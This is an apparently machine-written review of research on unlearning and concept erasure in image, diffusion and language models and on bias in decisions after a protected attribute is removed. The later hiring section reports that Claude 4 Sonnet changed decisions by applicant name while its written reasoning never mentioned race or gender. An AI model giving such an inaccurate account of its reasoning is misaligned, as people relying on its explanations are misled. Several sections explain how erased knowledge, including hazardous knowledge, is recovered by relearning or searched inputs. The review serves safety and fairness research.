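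Networks also lose access to old knowledge when nobody is trying to remove it. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on one set of classes after another and tracked the features the networks had used for earlier sets. Many of these features seemed to disappear after later training. A linear map fitted from the new representations back to the old ones recovered a large share of the missing features, but the share fell as more sets followed. A network can thus stop using information it still contains because later training has moved that information to other directions.

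### Reactivating internal features

A new readout tests only the last representation. *Suppression or Deletion* intervenes earlier, in the middle layers of a vision transformer. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and trained it on two ten-class tasks. They then applied 12 methods to make it forget birds in one task and petrol pumps in the other. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 or 40 features that respond to the forgotten class. Deleting these features from the original network lowered its accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point, so the network relies on them to recognize the class.

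For each test picture, the researchers ran both the original and the unlearned network and changed every chosen feature in the unlearned one to

new strength = u + 10(o − u)

where u is the feature's strength in the unlearned network and o is its strength in the original. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% in at least one of three layers on both tasks. Some methods went from 0% to 100%. One method, EU-K, resets whole layers of the network, and its accuracy stayed at 0% everywhere.

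The researchers conclude that most methods suppress a class and that resetting layers deletes it, but the design supports a narrower conclusion. The values of o come from the original network processing the same picture, so the test itself supplies the information about birds. A high score therefore shows that the later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network still computes those features. The factor of 10 also makes the intervention very strong. If a feature has strength 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned network, the new strength is 21, seven times the original value. A score of 0% is ambiguous, since the features may be gone or the reset layers may no longer be able to use them.

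The control network failed the test as badly as the unlearned networks. To make it, the researchers took the network from before the ten-class training and trained it only on the nine classes other than birds. It never answered "bird", yet restoration raised its accuracy on birds to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They attribute this to features from the earlier training on ImageNet-21K, which the nine-class training did not remove. If they are right, the network is a fair control for forgetting this dataset's birds, which it never saw, but not for forgetting what birds look like. Another explanation is that the intervention may be strong enough to push almost any network towards answering "bird", in which case the test would reveal little about memory. Making equally strong changes to unrelated features would help to tell these explanations apart.

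### Networks small enough to inspect

In a very small network, researchers can follow a feature from input to output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct them. Each of the 16 stands for a feature that an input has or lacks. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis and trained the networks to stop outputting B.

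The output for B is max(0, s + b), where s is a score computed from the compressed numbers and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose s is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when neither feature is present. With a bias of −0.7, the output is zero in both cases, so B seems to be gone. Raising the bias to −0.2 makes the outputs 0.4 and zero, so B is visible again.

This is roughly what happened when the researchers kept the compressing part of the network fixed. After suppression, the output ranked inputs with B above inputs without it in 50.5% of pairs, which is about chance. Resetting the single bias to its earlier value raised this to 81.5%. The recovery was partial. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B.

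Another intervention, replacing the negative total with its absolute value, did not work. It made the output for B much larger, but mainly on inputs that contained only A. In the invented example, A alone gives s = −0.6, so the absolute value of the total is 1.3, compared with 0.1 for an input with B. The altered output ranked most pairs of inputs in the wrong order. Because an output can grow without becoming informative, a restoration test has to include inputs that lack the concept.

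When training could also change the compressing part, the size of B's contribution to the compressed numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Resetting the bias then did not bring B back, and a linear probe barely beat chance. A probe built from decision trees still ranked 72.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 93.1% before suppression, but a small amount of noise reduced this to chance too. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's, shrank B's contribution nearly as much, because B's signal disturbs their reconstruction and training reduces the disturbance. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at full size.

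Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that learn logical formulas. A network outputs yes if all the variables in any one of several groups, called clauses, are true. Each clause represents a concept. The clauses can be read from the first-layer weights, so the researchers could compare how they were encoded before and after unlearning.

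The researchers tested three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task vector method records how the weights change when the network learns more about the clause, then subtracts that change. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. After applying each method, the researchers trained the resulting network further on one of three kinds of data. They counted the passes until the network detected the clause 80% of the time, stopping after 60 if it never did.

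| Method | Target clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, and never in 54% of runs |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, and never in 17% of runs |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the encoding almost unchanged. The clause came back in many runs even though the new training data contained no example of it, which is hard to explain as new learning. Distillation produced completely different weights. Since the distilled network had never trained on the target clause, its 17 passes also show roughly how many are needed to learn the clause anew. The comparison is imperfect because this network failed to learn the clause from data on all clauses together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding has little room for another clause.

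They also found that retraining moved the weights almost exactly along the line of the earlier edit, and they conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding. For a clause of four variables, random movement would put about 42% of the change along that line on average, while the measured shares were above 90%. Symmetry may explain part of this. If unlearning lowers all four weights of a clause about equally, any training that raises them equally will look like a reversal.

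### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Image generators raise the same problem in a form that people can see. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and combines the two:

prediction = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt)

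A larger ω makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. An editor can steer the generator away from a concept by adding a similar term that points the other way. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that steering with a broad description of unsafe content fails when weak and damages harmless parts of the picture when strong.

Other methods, which researchers also call concept erasure, change the generator's weights. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind commonly trained the generator to treat the unwanted concept as a fixed neutral concept or an empty prompt. This changes what the generator draws in response to a word, but doesn't necessarily change what it can draw.

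*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could erase a concept. In avoidance, the edit interferes with the prompt's guidance, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches. In destruction, the guidance still works, but the generator has become unlikely to produce a church with any prompt or with none, so a request for a church produces something similar that the generator can still draw.

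The researchers tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, after four kinds of request. For "searched input", they looked for an input that would bring the concept out. In "completion", the original generator performed the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited one finished the picture. In "added noise", they put extra noise back at every step and kept the most promising of several attempts. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the edit should have preserved.

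| Method | Concept's name | Searched input | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

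All seven methods look successful in the first column. UCE and ESD-x change only the part of the network through which the prompt influences the picture, and the concept returned in most of their pictures under two of the tests. Gradient ascent and the task vector make the concept itself less likely. With these two methods the concept returned much less often, but unrelated concepts were harmed more. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

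The erasure methods' results also depend on the test. STEREO withstood inputs found by searching for ones that bring the concept back, but the concept still appeared in a fifth of the completed pictures. The task vector did well on all four tests in the table, yet the generator could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when the researchers gave it the painting with the middle missing. The classification scores for that test are weak evidence, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied.

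Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that light further training brings back concepts that UCE and ESD had erased, often with good visual quality. They also note that people use the same techniques to teach a generator new subjects from a handful of pictures. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning, and testing a generator trained without the concept would show how much. After unlearning by gradient ascent, inputs found by search brought the concept back in only 0.6% of pictures, which is partial evidence that such inputs can't teach a generator to draw just any concept. But gradient ascent had damaged the generator in general, which may have made every concept harder to draw.

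### Retraining language models on other facts

Deeb and Roger applied their test of independent facts to Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. They tried three unlearning methods. The first raises the model's error on the facts to forget while keeping it low on other text. The second, called RMU, pushes the model's representations of the unwanted material towards a random direction. The third trains the model on wrong answers. The test material included dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and a set of questions about hazardous subjects from which they removed overlapping items.

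Retraining an unlearned model on four fifths of the facts it was meant to forget brought back most of the remaining fifth. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate overstates the surviving knowledge a little, because some guesses are correct. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model answering at random would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean that about 83% of the knowledge above the guessing level had survived.

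The facts in these tests came from the model's original training. Several benchmarks instead teach a model invented facts, so that researchers can be sure where the knowledge came from. Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, and found that such tests can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is.

Later work also indicates that the remaining knowledge is in the parameters. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, list a 2025 paper by Hong and colleagues on "parametric knowledge traces" among several that found recoverable traces of the target knowledge after unlearning. They add that the result can depend on the form of the question. A model may fail to produce an answer in its own words but still choose it from four options.

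### Editing parameters instead of activations

One response to these findings is to remove the concept's features from the weights, but many methods based on sparse autoencoders only dampen features while the model runs. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) dampened features in this way to make four small language models forget invented authors. In the two largest models, autoencoders with more features made the damage more selective. With 64,000 features, the edit raised the error on the forgotten authors between five and six times as much as on the others. But the effect lasts only while the autoencoder is part of the computation. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting such an edit as certified deletion, or taking a higher error as proof that the information cannot be recovered.

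*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses the autoencoder only to find features that are much more active on the unwanted text than on related harmless text, then trains the model to suppress them on the unwanted text. The change is in the weights, so it remains when the autoencoder is removed. On questions about hazardous biology, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad exam fell by less than a point. PISCES uses such features to edit the weights directly, without further training. Suslik and colleagues report its results separately from their main comparison because it suppresses free-form answers but works poorly against multiple-choice questions.

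Suslik and colleagues argue that these methods overlook one place where a language model stores knowledge, the table that gives each word or piece of a word its first vector. Their addition, EMBER, breaks those vectors into shared components and subtracts the components that belong to the concept:

new vector = old vector − δ × (sum of the concept's components)

The number δ sets the strength of the edit. For a concept such as Harry Potter, the edit changes at most 174 entries of the table. In one example, a model edited to forget Harry Potter could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

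The test covered 18 concepts, from World War II to cannabis. For each one, the edited models were trained on a few paragraphs about it. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Edit | Llama, after the edit | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after the edit | Gemma, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | – | 73 | – |
| RMU | 23 | 70 | 43 | 56 |
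| CRISP | 37 | 76 | 33 | 55 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22 | 47 | 30 | 47 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27 | 52 | 29 | 42 |
| Direct edits with EMBER | 29 | 35 | 38 | 44 |

On Llama, relearning undid most of the effect of CRISP and RMU. Both methods change the weights, so changing the weights was not enough to prevent relearning. EMBER improved both methods, and the combination in the last row, EMBER with direct edits to other weights, gained only six points from relearning. However, that combination also lowered Llama's accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, from 92% to 76%.

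Comparing rows is informative because all the models received the same kind of training. A single row is harder to interpret. The training paragraphs were about the concept, so they may have taught the models some of the answers, and the table has no model that never knew the concept. Some of Llama's rise from 23% to 70% after RMU could therefore be new learning. EMBER also doesn't change the matrix that turns the last representation back into words, so traces of the concept may survive there.

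### Distillation into a fresh model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* makes the most direct comparison with a control. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean text and a second, the control, on only the English text. In a parallel experiment with arithmetic, the control learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. They then trained the first model to imitate the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, including on the material the control had not been taught. This is the best result an unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve. Yet when the researchers trained both models on that material, the first model learned it much faster than the control.

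They repeated the experiment with a student that started from random weights. It matched the control's outputs as closely as the first student had, but it relearned at about the control's speed. The two students gave the same answers and differed only in their starting weights, so the first student's fast relearning must have come from what remained in its weights.

In practice a developer has no perfect control to imitate, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the resulting models into fresh ones. These students resisted relearning far better than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as well as the control. How robust a student was depended on its teacher. In the arithmetic task, the teacher produced with RMU had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a teacher produced with another method, and the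 RMU teacher's student was less robust.

Distilling a whole model costs a great deal of computing power. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number β sets the scale of the noise. When α is zero the model is unchanged, and as α approaches 1 little of the old model remains. Higher values of α make the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes more compute. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the material, using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also improved resistance on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

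Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, which also had new weights, were similarly slow to recover the unlearned knowledge. Suppression seems to depend on old weights that a later edit leaves mostly in place, and a new student network trained on the teacher's answers doesn't inherit those weights.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who can choose the training data may prefer to leave the material out. The controls in these experiments were trained this way, so they show the effect of perfect filtering. They learn the material more slowly than models relearn it after most unlearning methods. Of the alternatives tested here, only distillation came close to filtering.

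Deeb and Roger and the UNDO researchers all call perfect filtering impractical for the enormous datasets behind large language models, since someone would have to check all of the text. UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, because an ordinary unlearning step can work from a small sample. Filtering is also harder outside the laboratory because dangerous biology is much harder to separate from the rest of biology than Korean is from English. Filtering only the last stage of training may achieve little, as the vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K suggests.

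A model trained on filtered data can still learn the excluded material later. Seven of the ten classifiers that Yong and colleagues trained without aeroplanes learned to recognise them from five pictures, though they became much worse at recognising other classes. A student model distilled from an unlearned model has the same limitation, because its new owner can train it on the missing material.

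## Measured bias in decisions after a concept is removed

Someone who removes gender from a model to make it fair cares more about whom the model accepts, rejects or misjudges than about what it still contains. Researchers can measure these outcomes by comparing the model's decisions across groups of people. The results often differ from what they would expect after probing the model.

### The true positive rate gap

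A classifier's true positive rate for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it classifies correctly. The true positive rate gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. Suppose a test set contains biographies of 100 female and 400 male surgeons, and the classifier recognises 55 of the women and 280 of the men:

gap = 55/100 − 280/400 = 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15

A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would overlook 45% of the women and 30% of the men. To summarise the gaps for C professions in one number, researchers usually take the root mean square:

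overall gap = √((gap₁² + … + gap_C²) / C)

Squaring stops opposite gaps from cancelling. If the gap is −0.15 for surgeons, 0.15 for nurses and 0 for teachers, the plain average is zero but the overall gap is about 0.12.

A gap of zero is not always an improvement. If the classifier also recognised only 55% of the male surgeons, the gap would disappear without helping any women, which is called levelling down. The gap also leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. Equalised odds is a stricter standard that requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive decision, regardless of the correct answer.

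Linear guardedness guarantees none of these. It gives men and women the same average score overall, but the true positive rate gap compares decisions about men and women in the same profession. As the study of chest tubes showed, equal overall averages can force a difference between people with the same label. Researchers therefore have to measure how erasure affects the gap.

### Erasing gender from biographies

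*LEACE* reports such a measurement on the Bias in Bios biographies, using a linear classifier that predicts profession from BERT's final representations.

| Representations and classifier | Accuracy | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure cut the gap by 58% and lowered accuracy by two points. The remaining gaps also followed stereotypes less closely, with the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women falling from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, leaving it only a fifth smaller than before erasure.

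The representations were equally guarded before and after refitting, so guardedness can't explain the difference between 0.084 and 0.158. As in the earlier examples of refitting, the new classifier probably relied more on proxies, here features that differ between men and women in the same profession.

This matters when one organisation erases gender and another trains the readout. The first organisation can promise that linear scores will have the same average for men and women, at least on similar data, but it can't promise a small gap in decisions, because that depends on a readout that hasn't been trained yet. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves a related result, that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier and every population. Suppose a representation records only whether an applicant has long or short experience, and the same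 share of men and women have long experience in the original data. A classifier that accepts people with long experience satisfies demographic parity on that data, but not at a company where most of the experienced applicants are men.

### Whether less recoverable gender means fairer decisions

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used word vectors to test an assumption behind much of the work on debiasing, that less bias in the representations will lead to less bias in the output. They measured bias in the vectors with an association test, which checks, for example, whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers. They then made the vectors more or less biased, trained hundreds of models on them and measured the bias in the models' output. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers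 to, where a biased model makes more mistakes if the farmer in the sentence is "she". Another was to detect hate speech. Bias in the vectors and bias in the output were positively correlated in a few settings, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that comparisons of bias in word vectors with bias in output often measured different stereotypes, such as girls preferring literature to maths in one and doctors being men in the other. When they matched the stereotypes, they found moderate to high correlations for some measures of output bias and almost none for others. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) corrected for similar mismatches in 19 language models and still found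 that the measures need not correlate. However, *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input vectors of an older type of language model changed the bias in its later behaviour.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the weak correlations are unsurprising, because a model's associations and its performance for different groups can be independent.

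An association test is a crude measure of what a representation contains, so a probe might predict unfair decisions better. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with several debiasing methods, then tested whether a neural network could recover the protected attribute from the classifiers' final representations. One task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with African-American or Standard American English as the attribute. The other was to predict profession from biographies, with gender as the attribute. The table gives the overall true positive rate gap in percentage points and the neural network's accuracy in percent.

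| Method | Tweets, gap | Tweets, attribute recovered | Biographies, gap | Biographies, attribute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversary | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Resampling | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| Attribute as input | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Mixing the groups | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |

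The model that received the attribute as an input had some of the smallest gaps, although the neural network recovered the attribute every time. This input can help because the training tweets were skewed, with 80% of the happy ones in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. A model that receives the dialect as an input, and whose training balances the groups, can learn not to treat dialect as a sign of mood.

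Shen and colleagues' own method, which mixes the representations of the two groups, hid the attribute best on both tasks, but on the biographies its gap was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Across all the methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and having a small gap was 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies. These estimates are rough because they rest on five groups of methods, but the individual cases are enough to show that hiding the attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair decisions.

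### What recoverable gender predicts about retraining

How easily gender can be recovered from a model's representations may predict the bias of a future readout better than that of the current one. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies that they had altered in different ways. They then froze the network and trained a new readout on the original biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between a profession's true positive rate gap and its share of women. They measured how easily a probe can recover gender by compression, which is higher when gender is easier to learn from the representations.

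| Training biographies | Compression | Bias | Bias with new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by leaving some out | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating some | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving out biographies until each profession had as many women as men reduced the bias most, but nearly all of the bias returned with the new readout. This also reduced the bias when the researchers did not train RoBERTa itself, so the whole improvement came from the readout.

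Compression explained about 5% of the variation in this bias measure before the new readout and 30% afterwards. Orgad and colleagues conclude that high compression is a warning sign of superficial debiasing. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the models came from only four kinds of training data. Removing gendered words led to much lower compression than leaving out biographies, but the two models ended up with almost the same bias, 0.71 and 0.70. The relationship was much stronger on the pronoun task, where compression explained over 70% of the variation in several bias measures before and after the new readout.

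In a later experiment, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the stereotyped and the opposite answer fell from 0.560 to 0.059. The researchers then used the model's representations to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The difference in error rates between men and women, measured by equalised odds, fell only from 0.312 to 0.291.

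The effect was small but fairly consistent. When the researchers fine-tuned three language models as classifiers on three datasets, 23 of 27 fairness measurements improved. In one large exception, the difference in error rates for Llama on a dataset of German loans rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Ordinary unlearning of the stereotypes, without a term that keeps the two answers balanced, reversed Gemma 2's bias, so that it gave the opposite answer with a probability of almost 1.

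### Removing race and gender while a model screens applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that editing the activations directly had a much larger effect. They gave language models 111 real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a Black or a White person, or a man or a woman. Economists had used the same design on human employers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2004 study in which CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

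The measure of bias is the difference in interview rates between identical CVs. It tests output independence directly, without anyone having to decide which applicants deserve an interview.

Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts this worked, and the four open models tested showed racial differences below 2 percentage points. When the prompt included a company's name, location and description of its culture, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points with the same details. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on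 which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name did.

The edit to the open models works as follows:

1. *Average.* Run the model on a separate set of invented scenarios and compute its average activations for each group, such as Black and White people.
2. *Find a direction.* Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
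3. *Find the midpoint.* Measure how far each group's average extends along u, and let b be the value halfway between them.
4. *Move everyone to the midpoint.* At every layer and for every word, replace the activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

If the two averages have components of 3 and 1 along u, then b is 2, and every activation's component along u becomes 2. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the component to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

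Editing with directions for both race and gender usually reduced the differences to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The directions came from texts that stated race or signalled it with names, so the edit had generalised to alumni groups as a proxy for race. Scores on a broad exam fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma 2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 model and by 3.7 for the smaller one.

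This edit does not make the representations linearly guarded. Because step 2 rescales the entries, u usually points in a slightly different direction from the difference between the averages, so some of that difference remains. For example, if the difference is (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the edit leaves (−0.4, 0.8). A probe could therefore still find race. Karvonen and Marks were not trying to prevent this, and they note that an edited model may retain the knowledge that people associate nursing with women. Their result is a good example of removing a bias without removing the related capability.

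The test was limited because most prompts lacked job descriptions and the researchers compared only two races and two genders. Equal interview rates also don't show that a model picks the best candidates. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model would need its developer to apply it. Nguyen and Tan used a different method to erase race from two small models. It reduced bias by about half, but it worked poorly on new prompts.

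### Hiring audits in 2026

Later audits found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61, and its 2026 model showed no significant difference. Among models from 2024 onwards, every significant difference favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. A fixed bonus for one group would have increased the bias in some of these models, whereas moving everyone to a midpoint doesn't require knowing which group a model favours.

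Removing race and gender does not address bias on other attributes, such as disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black job candidates but penalised disabled ones. The paper traces this to alignment, the later stage of training that makes models follow instructions and human preferences. Alignment shifted the models' representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds.

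Other concepts can also bias the decision. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used the same 111 CVs, changing the models' activations along a direction that represents expertise altered their hiring rates. The paper concludes that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions that models encode. Finding no difference with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts, as the company descriptions had already shown.

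### Removing gender from the text

Employers who can't edit a model can delete names and pronouns from applications, but this leaves many clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred ethnicity from anonymised CVs mainly through the languages applicants spoke, and gender mainly through their activities. Its score for recognising ethnicity was 0.882 out of 1 with the languages included and 0.107 without them.

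In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) measured both the clues to gender that remain after explicit signs are removed and the effect of those clues on decisions. They used 24,000 artificial CVs, each with a fair score and a score biased by gender, and trained models on the biased scores, as an employer with a history of discrimination would. Removing the explicit signs lowered a classifier's accuracy in recognising gender from at least 96.9% to between 74.5% and 80.2%, depending on which language model produced the representations.

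They then checked how many of the 100 best applicants by the fair scores appeared in each model's top 100. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of qualified men and the share of qualified women that each model found. Two columns are for models trained against an adversary.

| Source of representations | Original text | Original text, adversary | Gender removed from text | Gender removed, adversary |
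|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| MPNet | 54.5 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| OpenAI's small model | 52.7 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 |

Editing the text reduced the difference more than the adversary did, even though it left gender fairly easy to recognise. Using both was sometimes worse than editing the text alone.

The smallest difference between men and women did not always come with the best results for women. With RoBERTa and the adversary, the model found 44 of the 49 qualified men and 35 of the 51 qualified women. With gender removed from the text, it found 39 of the men and 34 of the women. The difference shrank from 21.2 to 12.9 percentage points because the model missed five more men, though it also missed one more woman.

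### Race and sex in medical images

Networks can also recognise attributes that the data doesn't explicitly state. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. This shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to detect disease uses that information or makes more mistakes because of it.

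In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that true and false positive rates differed by race and sex. Part of the difference disappeared when they resampled the test patients to make the groups more alike in other respects, including how common each disease was. Some unequal error rates therefore reflect the makeup of the test set rather than how the network treats race.

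Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found stronger evidence that encoding matters. They studied X-rays and images of skin and eyes, and concluded that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts. Correcting the shortcuts reduced the differences in error rates between demographic groups on data like the training data, but this advantage often disappeared at new hospitals. The models that tended to be fairest at new hospitals were those that encoded demographic attributes least.

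This test differs from Shen and colleagues', which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model that uses race as a shortcut to predict disease relies on how the two are related in the training hospital, and that relationship can change elsewhere. Encoding race only weakly may protect a model against that change, even if it makes little difference on data from the training hospital. However, the medical result is a correlation across models, so it does not show that erasing race from a trained network would help. In the chest-tube study, linear erasure made it harder for a linear detector to find collapsed lungs in patients who had already received treatment.

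### Correcting a toxicity classifier through its concepts

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) corrects a toxic-comment classifier at the level of concepts. Such classifiers can mistake a harmless mention of an identity, such as a religion, for abuse. This one computes concept scores at several layers of a language model, passes them through gates that can weaken or block each score, and predicts toxicity from the result. The concepts are unnamed until after training, when another language model proposes names based on the phrases that activate each one.

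Changing the gates can reduce some of the classifier's sensitivity to identity terms without retraining the underlying language model, but Ranjbar and colleagues call the experiment "not a complete fairness solution". They also warn that some concepts may have no clean human name. This limits such corrections, because a gate labelled "religion" may block only part of what the classifier uses to recognise religion, or may also block something else.

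### Discrimination law

Ignoring a protected attribute is not a complete legal defence, because the law in many places also covers results. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that have a disparate impact by race or sex, among other attributes, unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. European Union Directive 2006/54/EC and the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 similarly prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. None of these claims requires proof that the employer used the attribute, so an employer can lose even if its model never received gender or had it erased. A US executive order of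 April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under Title VII. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, which rules out some of the simplest corrections.

### What a developer has to measure

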